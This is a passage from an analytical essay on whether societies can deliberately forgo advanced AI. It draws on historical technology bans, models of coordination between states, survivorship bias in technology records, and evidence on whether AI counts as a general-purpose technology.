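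In the earlier example, one ruler had an 80 per cent chance of staying in power if he permitted a technology and a 100 per cent chance if he blocked it. Suppose that blocking it also exposes him to a probability *q* of conquest by a better-equipped neighbour, while permitting it carries no such risk. His chance of staying in power if he blocks it is then 1 − *q*. If he cares only about keeping power, he should permit the technology once *q* exceeds 20 per cent. This fits Russia, which had little reason to fear invasion under Nicholas I, having defeated Napoleon in his elder brother's reign, and which changed its policy after the Crimean War. It also fits Japan before and after Perry's squadron arrived.

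The danger *q* depends on what the neighbours do. If they give up the same technology, the ruler no longer needs it for defence and can go back to blocking it. But he is also newly tempted to adopt it, because he could become the only one to have it. Whether mutual restraint lasts therefore depends on how soon each side would notice cheating, and on whether the first to cheat gains an advantage the others cannot undo.

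### Song China and the regions that did not industrialise

Song China (960–1279) is the obvious counterexample to the claim that political division drives invention. It had movable type, gunpowder weapons, the magnetic compass and paper money, most of them centuries before Europe. In *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, a review of Walter Scheidel's book *Escape from Rome*, Koyama (2021) replies that societies like Song China could grow in bursts through trade and cities but probably could not sustain growth through innovation, though this does not explain the inventions themselves.

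A better reply is that the Song shared the region with the Liao, Western Xia and Jin states and fought all of them, so their gunpowder weapons may be a product of rivalry. The historian Tonio Andrade, whom Koyama cites, questions the usual contrast with Europe by pointing out that China was often divided and at war until 1683, though he accepts that rivalry between states encouraged military invention. In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) count 1,008 years between AD 0 and 1800 in which one authority ruled China, little more than half the period.

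They mainly argue that unity and division each had drawbacks. China faced a severe threat from one direction, the nomads of the northern steppe, and small states could not afford to defend themselves against it. Europe faced weaker threats from several sides, which favoured several separate defences. They estimate that each additional nomadic attack per decade raised the long-run probability of a unified China by 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points.

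Unity spared China the waste of constant war between neighbours. Its taxes were lower than Europe's, and its population grew faster in peacetime. The lower taxes fit poorly with the simplest reading of Jones, in which the freedom to leave keeps rulers from taking too much. European rulers had to pay for wars, and they took more. But when a Chinese dynasty collapsed, the whole country could collapse with it. Before 1750 China had five wars with estimated death tolls above five million, while Europe had two.

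The same trade-off applies to decisions about technology. A single government can impose a ban on everyone, whether mistaken or wise, and dividing power among several governments makes both kinds less likely. People who celebrate Europe's division usually have mistaken bans in mind, such as the censorship of Galileo, but division makes it just as hard to maintain a ban that everyone would be better off keeping.

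Mokyr concedes that political fragmentation is not enough to explain Europe's growth. India and the Middle East were divided for much of their history, and Africa was even more divided, yet none of them industrialised first. Koyama adds that most of the research compares Europe only with China, and nobody can yet say how much fragmentation mattered.

These objections weaken the theory more as an explanation of the industrial revolution than as an explanation of failed bans. Explaining why modern growth began in Europe requires showing why rivalry produced new machines there but not in India. Explaining why a ban failed doesn't require that comparison, because it is enough that somebody outside already had the technology and that people could see it working.

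### Ten states, fifty states

A worldwide ban looks hopeless when the world is divided into many states, because every state must keep it. Suppose that *N* independent states all ban a technology, and that each keeps its ban over some fixed period with probability 0.9. The probability that all of them keep it is 0.9^*N*, which is 0.35 for ten states and about 0.005 for fifty. For the 114 states that Ko and his co-authors count in Europe in 1300, it is about six in a million.

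In this calculation, *N* should include only states that could use the technology if they wanted to, and most of those 114 were too small or poor to matter for something like ocean shipping. The 0.9 also applies to a particular period. If that period is ten years and the risk stays constant, a single state has only a 0.73 chance of keeping its ban for thirty.

The most doubtful assumption is independence, which means that one state's decision tells us nothing about another's. Suppose instead that with probability *c* some common cause decides for all the states together, and that otherwise each decides alone. Any one state still keeps its ban with probability 0.9, but the probability that all of them do becomes

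*P* = 0.9*c* + (1 − *c*)0.9^*N*

| Probability of a common decision (*c*) | One state | Ten states | Fifty states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

If fifty states decide together half the time, instead of always deciding separately, the chance of a complete ban rises from one in two hundred to nearly one in two, even though no individual state is more likely to ban the technology.

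A treaty can link states' decisions, because a government that might have abandoned a ban if it were acting alone will often keep it while others do. Inspections and penalties can also make each state more likely to comply. If each of fifty states independently had a 0.99 probability of keeping a ban, the probability that all of them would keep it would be 0.61.

If governments all fear that a technology would harm whoever uses it, they do not want to copy a neighbour that breaks a ban on it. But evidence can change all their minds at once, as it did with the biologists who relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA.

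When only a few suppliers make the equipment needed to build a technology, a ban depends on fewer governments, until someone else learns to make that equipment. If fifty states could build the technology, but only with equipment from one of three suppliers, each in a different state, and each supplier's government upholds the ban with probability 0.9, then the ban survives with probability 0.73, whatever the other forty-seven states want.

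Linked decisions also fail together. If fifty states decided independently and each had a 10% chance of breaking the ban, about five would break it on average. If a common cause determined every state's decision, either all fifty would keep the ban or all fifty would drop it. Failing together is hardly worse when a technology is dangerous in anyone's hands, since one violator may be enough to cause the harm. But if the harm grows with the number of users, a ban that a few independent states break could be the better result.

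### Bans that left rivals outside

Governments imposed nearly all the historical restrictions unilaterally. The Ming court restricted ocean ships without consulting Portugal, and Britain aimed its machinery laws at its competitors. Germany, Italy and Austria each gave up nuclear power while France kept its reactors. These cases are good evidence that a ban comes under pressure when capable rivals stay outside it, but they provide almost no evidence about a ban that includes those rivals, because in none of them did the main competitors agree to forgo a general-purpose technology together.

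The lack of attempts still gives the no-precedent claim some support. Rulers had centuries to agree to suppress printing or steam, and they never did. Rivals seldom want to give up the same thing at the same time, and each would suspect the others of cheating. This should lower anyone's estimate of the chance that states will reach such an agreement over AI, but it is weaker evidence that an agreement would fail once made.

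Few governments thought that steam or electricity endangered the country that used it, so they had no reason to attempt an agreement. When governments did see a common danger, they sometimes acted together. Koyama notes that every bid to dominate early modern Europe, from the Habsburgs to Napoleon, met a coordinated response from the other powers. These alliances opposed a state rather than a technology, and their members often quarrelled, but they show that competing states do not always decide independently.

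The closest technological parallels are the national bans on human cloning and heritable genome editing, which have mostly held without a binding world treaty. But demand for both was weak, and no government expected to lose a war or a market by banning them.

### The United States and China

Frontier AI has fewer capable producers than most earlier technologies did. Nearly all the companies that train the most capable models are American or Chinese, and they need very large numbers of specialised chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. They use this estimate to argue that inventions arrive almost as soon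 as they become possible. The estimate also implies that whoever controls the supply of chips has some control over when such models arrive.

If only two governments had to keep a pause and each did so with probability 0.9, the probability that both kept it would be 0.81, even if they decided independently. The small number of states is therefore an advantage over the Europe of 1300. But the figure of 0.9 is much harder to defend, because both governments regard AI as important to their economic and military strength, and each has reason to fear what the other would do with a lead. If the probability were 0.5 for each, the probability that both kept the pause would fall to 0.25.

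So far the United States has used its position in the supply chain to stay ahead. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, on terms that have changed several times. Britain's machinery laws and the Cold War limits on computer exports had a similar purpose. The controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply. If China succeeds, the two governments will lose one of the easiest ways to check compliance with a later agreement.

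The evidence from 2026 on shared fear is mixed. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for a slowdown, which is more agreement than most theories of competition would predict among direct rivals. But all three companies are American, and an agreement among them alone would leave out Chinese developers. The three companies would then face the same pressure as a guild with a rival in the next town.

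## Correcting for technologies that left no record

All the cases so far, from ocean ships to embryo editing, concern technologies that people built or at least debated in public. If engineers or officials dropped a promising technology early, it may be missing from history books and lists of general-purpose technologies. This can lead to survivorship bias, which comes from studying only the technologies that succeeded because the others left few documents. Complete records would correct that error, but they would not correct definitional bias, which arises when scholars define a class by wide adoption and so exclude anything forgone.

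### A class that only successes can join

Bekar and colleagues name three things that decide whether a new technology becomes general-purpose: its internal nature, how strongly it interacts with other technologies, and how efficiently it does its job. Hydrogen fuel cells fail on efficiency, so their potential does not qualify them. They had an engineering failure in mind, but their rule excludes technologies with unrealized potential whatever the cause, so it would also exclude a perfectly efficient fuel cell if governments had outlawed it in 1970.

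Suppose that 30 technologies in history had the potential to become general-purpose, and that people deliberately gave some of them up before they spread.

| Forgone, out of 30 | True rate | Technologies on the list | Forgone technologies on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30 | 0 |
| 5 | 17% | 25 | 0 |
| 15 | 50% | 15 | 0 |

If people gave up five of 30 such technologies, the list contains only the other 25. A historian who consults it may conclude that societies never forgo such technologies, although they did so one time in six. The last column is zero in every row, so it provides no evidence about the true rate.

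A technology is left off the list entirely only when everyone gives it up early. Printing stayed on the list however long Ottoman readers went without it, because other countries had adopted it. We can therefore still use the historical record to study local bans and technologies that people abandoned after wide use, but not to estimate how often the whole world drops a technology at the start.

### What goes missing from the record

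Even if historians changed the definition and agreed to count forgone technologies, they would still have to find them. If each of the five had a one in five chance of leaving documents that a historian would recognise, historians would find one on average, and the apparent rate would be one in 26, or about 4 per cent. The chance of finding none would be 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent.

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas gives two reasons to expect such gaps. First, people remember dangerous new weapons and failed treaties, while proposals that nobody built are barely remembered. Second, when a state did drop a project, later readers tend to assume that it knew the technology would never work, and that it would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas accepts that this is sometimes true, but adds that other projects ended because of infighting or political instability, and a few because of real concern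 about risk, treaties or public opinion.

Restraint can also make a technology look worse than it would have become. AI Impacts points out that manufacturers usually cut costs as they produce more, so a country that builds few reactors learns little about building them cheaply. It describes a similar problem in geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but evidence is lacking partly because they have blocked even small experiments. Scientists long avoided the subject, but after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. A historian writing just before that would have found little sign of a technology that AI Impacts values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.

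Material remains are no more reliable. In *No True Scotland*, Maas repeats the historian Benjamin Breen's example of wooden towers, 400 to 700 feet tall, that the Kushans built near modern Peshawar in the second century. Lightning repeatedly set them on fire, and they burned down entirely. Scholars add to the problem because, according to *Technologies in Decline*, they have mostly studied how new technologies emerge and seldom how old ones disappear.

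### Two collections of restraint

Two projects have tried to find the missing cases. Maas collected 160 or so candidates, including some that don't involve a decision to hold back. Some are inventions that people simply overlooked, such as the flying shuttle, which was introduced in 1733 after five thousand years of weaving. Others were delayed by accidents of funding, such as neural networks, which an early preference for other kinds of AI may have set back by decades. He rates each case for the strength of the restraint and its relevance to advanced AI, and calls the ratings subjective. Some of his published examples are weaker than they first appear, since Japanese villagers kept their guns under the Tokugawa and nobody decided to do without electric cars.

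AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter rule. It looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms to other people. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they have investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It also lists 11 plausible cases they have not investigated, from fracking to dietary restrictions.

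Neither list is a representative sample, because Maas and AI Impacts looked specifically for cases of restraint, and nobody counted the technologies that people worried about but adopted anyway. This biases the lists toward restraint, the opposite of the bias from missing records, so neither can be used to estimate how often restraint occurs. The lists do show that people sometimes forgo large gains. But of the three cases AI Impacts investigated, only nuclear power is even arguably a general-purpose technology.

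### Following technologies forward from the start

Medical researchers who studied only the patients still alive at the end of a treatment would overrate it, so they enrol patients first and then follow all of them. A historian can do the same with technologies:

1. Pick a date.
2. List the technologies that informed people then expected to spread through most of the economy, using budgets, investments and engineers' forecasts.
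3. Look up what happened to each one afterwards.
4. Code it as adopted, a technical failure, a commercial failure, deliberately restrained, or undecided.

The rate that matters is the share of workable technologies that people restrained.

Informed people are often wrong, and a list drawn up in 1950 might have left out the computer. Promoters also exaggerate, which adds technical and commercial failures to the list. These do no harm as long as the coder doesn't count them as cases of restraint.

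AI Impacts includes airships among its uninvestigated cases. In the 1920s the British government expected airships to link its empire and paid for two. The R101 crashed in France in 1930 on its way to India, killing 48 people, and Britain scrapped the other. Germany's *Graf Zeppelin* carried passengers to Brazil for years, but the *Hindenburg* burned in New Jersey in 1937, and within about two years flying boats were taking passengers across the Atlantic. Policy played a small part, since the United States refused to sell Germany helium, which does not burn, but airships were dangerous and aeroplanes soon did the job better. The case is therefore a technical failure followed by replacement.

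Molecular nanotechnology is harder to code. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that would build almost anything molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that such machines were impossible, which Drexler disputed. The United States began a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, but spent the money mostly on materials, electronics and chemistry. No government banned Drexler's machines, but nobody has seriously tried to build one. Drexler blamed officials who feared that talk of runaway replicators would frighten the public and endanger their funding. If he was right, there was some restraint, provided the machines were possible. Without a serious attempt to build one, we can't tell whether they were, so the case can only be coded "undecided".

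Supersonic passenger flight comes closest to deliberate restraint. In the 1960s American officials expected airlines to want about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Congress stopped funding the American design in 1971, after a campaign about noise, pollution and cost, and in 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land. The ban stood for more than fifty years before President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it in 2025. That is long enough to count as durably slowing a branch of aviation. But the Anglo-French Concorde was free to fly over the oceans, and only two airlines bought it, largely because it burned so much fuel. The ban closed off some of the best routes for supersonic aircraft, but they would probably have struggled even without it.

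None of the three is a clear case of a forgone general-purpose technology, which is mild evidence that definitional bias hides fewer cases than one might fear. But the three examples were hand-picked, and nobody seems to have compiled a complete list.

### Why a very valuable technology would be hard to miss

Defenders of the no-precedent claim can reasonably reply that important inventions tend to occur to several people at about the same time, so no single inventor or government can make one disappear. Barnett and colleagues cite Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, who independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937.

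Two writers have tried to measure how common this is. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and checked whether anyone else had been working on each. He counted earlier descriptions only if the device could plausibly have worked, and tried to exclude copies. He found multiple efforts for 105 of the inventions, and multiple successes or near-successes for 72. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other.

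Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives much lower estimates. Clancy concludes that only 2 to 3 per cent of typical scientific papers have a simultaneous rival. If the chance that somebody else publishes an abandoned idea is also 2 to 3 per cent a year, the probability that nobody has done so after twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, that probability is 12 per cent.

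The two results are compatible because promising ideas attract many more people. Clancy reports that in structural biology, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. He thinks the ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only later. Isolation can also keep researchers from learning of each other's work. After the Cold War, an American mathematician found that Soviet colleagues had done much of the work on a problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

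Simultaneous discovery makes survivorship bias less serious. If three groups had worked independently on each of the five forgone technologies above, and each group had a one in five chance of leaving a recognisable trace, the chance that historians would find no trace of any of the five would fall from 33 per cent to 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5 per cent. So if the world had given up something as valuable as electricity, somebody would probably have found the proposals by now.

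But definitional bias remains, because the standard lists would still omit a technology that ten groups proposed and governments then stopped. Potter's figures have the same weakness, because the timeline he used includes only inventions with a profound, global and lasting effect. That excludes anything that many people attempted and nobody was allowed to finish. Simultaneous discovery also shows only that ideas are hard to miss, and people can still refuse to use them. For example, laboratories in many countries know how to clone mammals, but dozens of governments have banned cloning people.

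### Convergence and its critics

Barnett and his fellow Mechanize founders also draw evidence from societies that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, the number zero, tax officials and professional armies. The founders infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses.

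Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, responds with the example of the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but had no carts or potter's wheels, even though the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts and wheelbarrows. The wheel is on the longest list of general-purpose technologies, so this is a major exception to the idea that people soon use whatever works. However, it is not a case of forgoing a technology, because there is no sign that anybody decided against wheeled transport.

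Maas argues that the claim that all civilisations converge has its own bias, which comes from how "civilisation" is defined. If a society counts as a civilisation only once it has monumental buildings, roads and a standing army, then every civilisation has them by definition. He proposes admitting convergent and divergent cases on equal terms, including those from societies without states, and then debating how much weight each deserves.

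Drago also calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable, since its defenders can always answer that a missing technology will arrive eventually. The cars in Mexico City today do not explain why people there went centuries without carts. He thinks people can at least influence the order in which technologies are invented, and cites the governments and investors who backed renewable energy long before it could compete with fossil fuels. That example is about speeding up a substitute, which is easier than giving up a technology. Drago co-founded a company that builds AI to assist people instead of replacing them, so he has a commercial stake in this dispute, as the Mechanize founders do.

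The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the determinists treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent. A civilisation that became better at acting on shared intentions could choose among the technologies open to it. This is more a possibility than a finding, but it identifies a limit of the historical evidence, since nearly all of it comes from societies that never tried to make such choices together.

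Even a determinist can reject the conclusion that resistance is pointless. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts that economic conditions largely shape societies, and takes up the Mechanize image of a stream running into a valley. Plenty of water sits in lakes and glaciers far above the sea, some of it for a very long time, and the Amish still live without much modern technology. But the Amish are a small group protected by a powerful state, so their example is weak evidence of how a country with rivals would fare. Keller's stronger point is that an inevitable outcome can still vary in when it happens and how much harm it does. Canada and India both left the British Empire, but India's independence came with mass displacement and hundreds of thousands of deaths.

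The philosopher Nick Bostrom has put the determinist view more carefully. *Technological completion conjecture* states that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease". The conjecture sets no date, so it is compatible with a delay of any length. It also concerns capabilities rather than particular technologies, so banning one line of research might not prevent a capability, because other research might still reach it.

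## Testing whether advanced AI is a general-purpose technology

Premise 2 of the no-precedent argument places advanced AI in the same class as steam and electricity. Many economists agree. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the usual reasons: AI has uses in nearly every sector, it keeps improving, and it helps people invent other things. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a 2025 OECD working paper, is more cautious and finds "considerable potential" based on early evidence.

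The word "AI" in such statements can refer to three different objects:

1. Machine learning in general, meaning programs that find patterns in data instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Spam filters, search rankings and fraud detection all use it.
2. Today's deployed models, such as the chatbots and coding agents that firms and households already use. Most of these are generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code.
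3. Future systems that would exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual work.

The American government has made ordinary AI easier to confuse with superintelligence. In September 2026 an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" while keeping the existing legal definition of AI, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports that the Census Bureau now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence" and gives pricing software as an example. The share of firms that did not know rose to 13.9 per cent, though IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) notes that nobody has established that the new wording caused the rise.

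### Improvement and supporting technologies

Two of the six characteristics that Bekar and colleagues require are easy to confirm for AI. It develops together with supporting technologies, and it began in a crude form and has grown more complex. OpenAI's language models grew from 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020.

*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) compares a $349 graphics chip from 2007 with a $299 one from 2024 that does about fifty times as many calculations per second. The comparison implies that the cost of a given amount of computing halved roughly every three years. Better algorithms helped even more. The paper cites an estimate that they halved the cost of training a comparable model about every eight months. Two of the researchers who made that estimate later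 co-founded Mechanize. By 2022, enlarging models was bringing diminishing returns, but developers found other ways to improve them, such as letting a model work through a problem for longer before it answers.

Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, argue that this joint progress counts against calling AI a general-purpose technology. They think of a general-purpose technology as a single component that many industries adopt. They see AI as a "large technical system", a term historians use for networks such as railways and electricity supply. AI's hardware, data and algorithms advance unevenly, and each is held up by the others, so no single one can be identified as the technology.

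This describes AI well but is a weak reason to exclude it. Railways and electricity are standard examples of large technical systems, and both appear on lists of general-purpose technologies. Bekar and colleagues also expect a general-purpose technology to have a cluster of supporting technologies.

### Spread across industries

Early studies of how widely AI would spread had to rely on indirect signs. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2023) used online job advertisements to compare machine learning with other emerging technologies, and judged that machine learning, together with related data-science skills, was relatively likely to become general-purpose. Vannuccini and Prytkova reached the opposite conclusion because they found that, although AI had many uses, few industries relied on it. In their data for 2017 to 2019, no single AI technology was in use or on trial at more than 3 per cent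 of American firms, and AI jobs made up at most 2.4 per cent of vacancies in any sector.

Those figures are now out of date. Baily and colleagues report that 10 per cent of job advertisements in the information sector, which includes software, mentioned AI skills in 2021, and 31 per cent did in May 2026. The average across all sectors was 7 per cent.

The Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 American firms every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 per cent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10 per cent did by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, so later figures form a separate series. By this broader measure, use rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early autumn 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which draws on the Census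 data. In health care and social assistance, outside the software industry, the rate reached 27.6 per cent. Willison calculates a rate of 40.7 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees.

Other surveys give higher figures because they cover different groups. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites one in which about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69 per cent said their firms actively used AI. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in its data were paying for an AI product by September.

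All of these measures count a firm as a user even if it uses AI very little. The executives in the four-country survey averaged 1.5 hours of use a week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57 per cent of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Jovanovic and Rousseau's one per cent threshold is harder to meet than it sounds, because it applies to a technology's share of an industry's power or capital, not to whether a firm used it in the past fortnight.

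AI therefore meets the narrower of Bekar and colleagues' definitions, which requires many uses across most of the economy. Whether it also meets the broader one, which requires wide use, depends on how deep the use has to be. Far more firms use AI now than when Vannuccini and Prytkova wrote, but most industries still rely on it only lightly, as they observed then.

### Inventions that AI has enabled

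Eloundou and colleagues (2024) estimated how many jobs language models could affect. People and a language model judged whether a model could at least halve the time needed for each task in an occupation without loss of quality. With a simple chat interface, only 1.8 per cent of jobs had more than half their tasks affected. Including additional software that developers had built or probably would build raised the share to 46 per cent. Most of the potential thus depended on further inventions, as it did with electric motors.

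Developers have since written much of that software. Baily and colleagues list coding agents that edit and test whole programs, agents that make medical appointments and submit insurance claims, and toolkits that connect models to robots. They also count ChatGPT, but it is an interface to a language model, and the definition requires inventions that are not part of the technology. Robots are a clearer case. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026), a study of patents from 1980 to 2019, found that AI increasingly spread by becoming part of applied products such as robots.

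American AI-related patents rose by about half after 2018 and have stayed near that level. Baily and colleagues take this as a sign of more research on generative AI, but more research on AI does not necessarily mean more inventions made possible by it. They also found that, in calls with investors, about 60 listed companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research. These mentions are better evidence that companies are talking about AI than that it has produced results.

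Individual scientific results are more convincing. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, a thousand times as many as laboratories had worked out by experiment. In 2025 a drug for lung scarring, with a target and molecule both found using AI, improved patients' breathing in a trial with 71 participants. The trial was too small to show that the drug works, but the result was enough to justify a larger one. The same year, Google DeepMind used its Gemini language models to search for better algorithms, one of which cut Gemini's own training time by about one per cent. This result is evidence about deployed models, whereas AlphaFold, which is not a chatbot, is evidence about machine learning in general. The Gemini result is also a small example of the feedback between a technology and its applications that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described.

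### Effects on work and productivity

Bekar and colleagues require some of the inventions to transform economic, political or social life. Machine learning in general probably met this condition before ChatGPT appeared. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb point out in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* that machine learning determines what people see in Google's search results, Facebook's news feed and Amazon's recommendations.

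The evidence for today's generative models is weaker. In the four-country survey, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Tabarrok reports that 95.7 per cent of American firms saw no change in employment from AI in the winter of 2025–26, and the rest were split almost evenly between gains and losses.

The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI, at least over short periods. TechInformed reports that in late 2025 just over 20 per cent of firms expected to use it within six months, and just over 21 per cent did. But the effect of AI is harder to predict than its use, and nobody can check the productivity forecast yet.

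Economists' estimates of AI's effect on annual growth vary by a factor of ten or more. World Commerce Review's *Should AI stay or should AI go?* contrasts forecasts of an extra 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year with Daron Acemoglu's figure of about 0.1 per cent. Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect tasks worth 4.6 per cent of output within ten years and cut their cost by an average of 14.4 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, applies the same framework sector by sector.

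This method counts savings on existing tasks and leaves out most of what people might later invent with the technology. An economist applying it to electricity in 1900 would have counted the cheaper power for the factory's central shaft and missed the assembly line. A low estimate is therefore poor evidence that AI is not a general-purpose technology, but economists can reach a high one only by assuming inventions that do not exist yet.

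General-purpose technologies also usually bring slow gains at first. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy. AI's small effect so far is therefore compatible with its being a general-purpose technology, but many technologies that never became general-purpose had small effects too.

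### Substitutes for AI

AI does worst on the requirement that a technology have no close substitutes. Vannuccini and Prytkova argue that firms could return to their earlier methods without their operations collapsing, and they still could for most of what today's models do. In a June 2025 household survey reported in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 35 per cent of adults said somebody in their household had used AI to find information, but only 4.5 per cent said somebody had used it instead of hiring a person. For most households, the nearest substitute was probably a search engine or their own effort.

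If all machine learning disappeared overnight, people could still write their own letters and programs, but more slowly. Some services would nearly vanish. No number of clerks could check every card payment in the moment before a bank approves it, and older software with fixed rules would do it badly.

A strict substitutes test would exclude most of today's deployed AI models as well as nuclear power. If defenders of the no-precedent claim exclude nuclear power because coal can replace it, they have to explain why people and older software do not count as replacements for AI.

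| Characteristic | Machine learning in general | Today's deployed models |
|---|---|---|
| Develops with supporting technologies | Yes | Yes |
| Enables other inventions | Yes | Yes in software, early results in science |
| Transforms economic, political or social life | Probably, through search, advertising and social media | Not yet clear |
| No close substitutes | In some uses | In few uses |
| Wide range of applications | Yes | Yes, but most firms use them lightly |
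| Begins crude and grows complex | Yes | Yes |

### A further step in computing

Some critics accept that AI is important but deny that it is a new general-purpose technology. Agrawal and colleagues leave the question open, and list as one possibility that AI is an extension of information technology. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, published by the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that AI is the latest stage of digital computing. The mathematics of neural networks dates from the 1940s, and recent progress depended on cheap processing and on the data that people had put on the internet. Baily and colleagues think generative AI has the marks of a general-purpose technology, but concede that it may be the "latest form" of the digital revolution.

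AI's dependence on computers does not settle whether it is a separate technology, because computers depend on electricity and still count separately. A better basis for separating AI from computing is that programmers have to specify what ordinary software does, while a trained model can perform tasks for which nobody knows how to write the rules. Whether that makes AI a new technology or a new branch of an old one depends largely on where one draws the boundary.

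ITIF uses its view to argue against strict regulation, but the view also weakens the no-precedent argument and so helps people who want to halt frontier AI. If AI is a branch of computing, a society could give up AI and keep its computers, and the relevant precedents would be the branches of biotechnology that governments closed while the rest of the field grew.

### Automating invention

Other economists think "general-purpose technology" understates what AI could become. In 1957 Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as an invention of a method of inventing, because it gave breeders a way to develop new varieties for each region. Vannuccini and Prytkova think AI is closer to this than to a general-purpose technology, since it helps search for new ideas. Baily and colleagues see signs that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and a method of inventing. *The impact of Artificial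 Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* (2024), an OECD paper, singles out AI's capacity for autonomy and self-improvement.

How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on how much of the work it can do. Suppose that models instantly finish a share *s* of a project's work, while people do the rest at their old pace. The project then runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 90 per cent multiplies it by ten. The speed-up has no limit only if people no longer have to do any of the work. Today's models can do some of the work, and the view that AI will transform invention altogether is mostly a forecast that AI will do all or nearly all of it.

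Even fully automated research would need laboratories, factories and customers. Kishtainy cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus that suggest most of the conditions for runaway growth are far from being met, partly because so much of the economy is physical work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a growing gap between models' performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

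Ding and Dafoe (2023) found in *Engines of power* that armed forces took decades to benefit fully from electricity, and that those with a strong civilian electrical industry behind them gained most. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in battle in 1904 but could not match Britain in electrifying its forces as a whole. If AI follows the same course, its adopters will not gain the quick and overwhelming advantage that the Mechanize argument requires.

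### Systems that nobody has yet deployed

Evidence supports classifying machine learning in general as a general-purpose technology, though there is a dispute over whether to count it separately from computing. There is also evidence that today's models are spreading, improving and enabling some inventions, but their power to transform the economy is still a forecast. For systems that surpass humans at nearly all intellectual work, the whole classification is a forecast, because nobody has observed such a system spreading through an economy.

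The argument for the forecast is that a system that could do any intellectual task would have more uses than electricity. But this follows from the description of the system, not from observation, and it assumes that people could control the system well enough to use it in those ways. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, there would be no economy for it to spread through.

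Future AI systems don't count as general-purpose technologies just because machine learning does. Heritable genome editing belongs to biotechnology, which is on the longer list, yet nobody concludes that editing embryos is a general-purpose technology. Superhuman AI might be far more general than embryo editing, but its defenders have to argue for this directly, because adoption figures for chatbots don't show it.

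## Comparing AI with the weapons and techniques that were forgone

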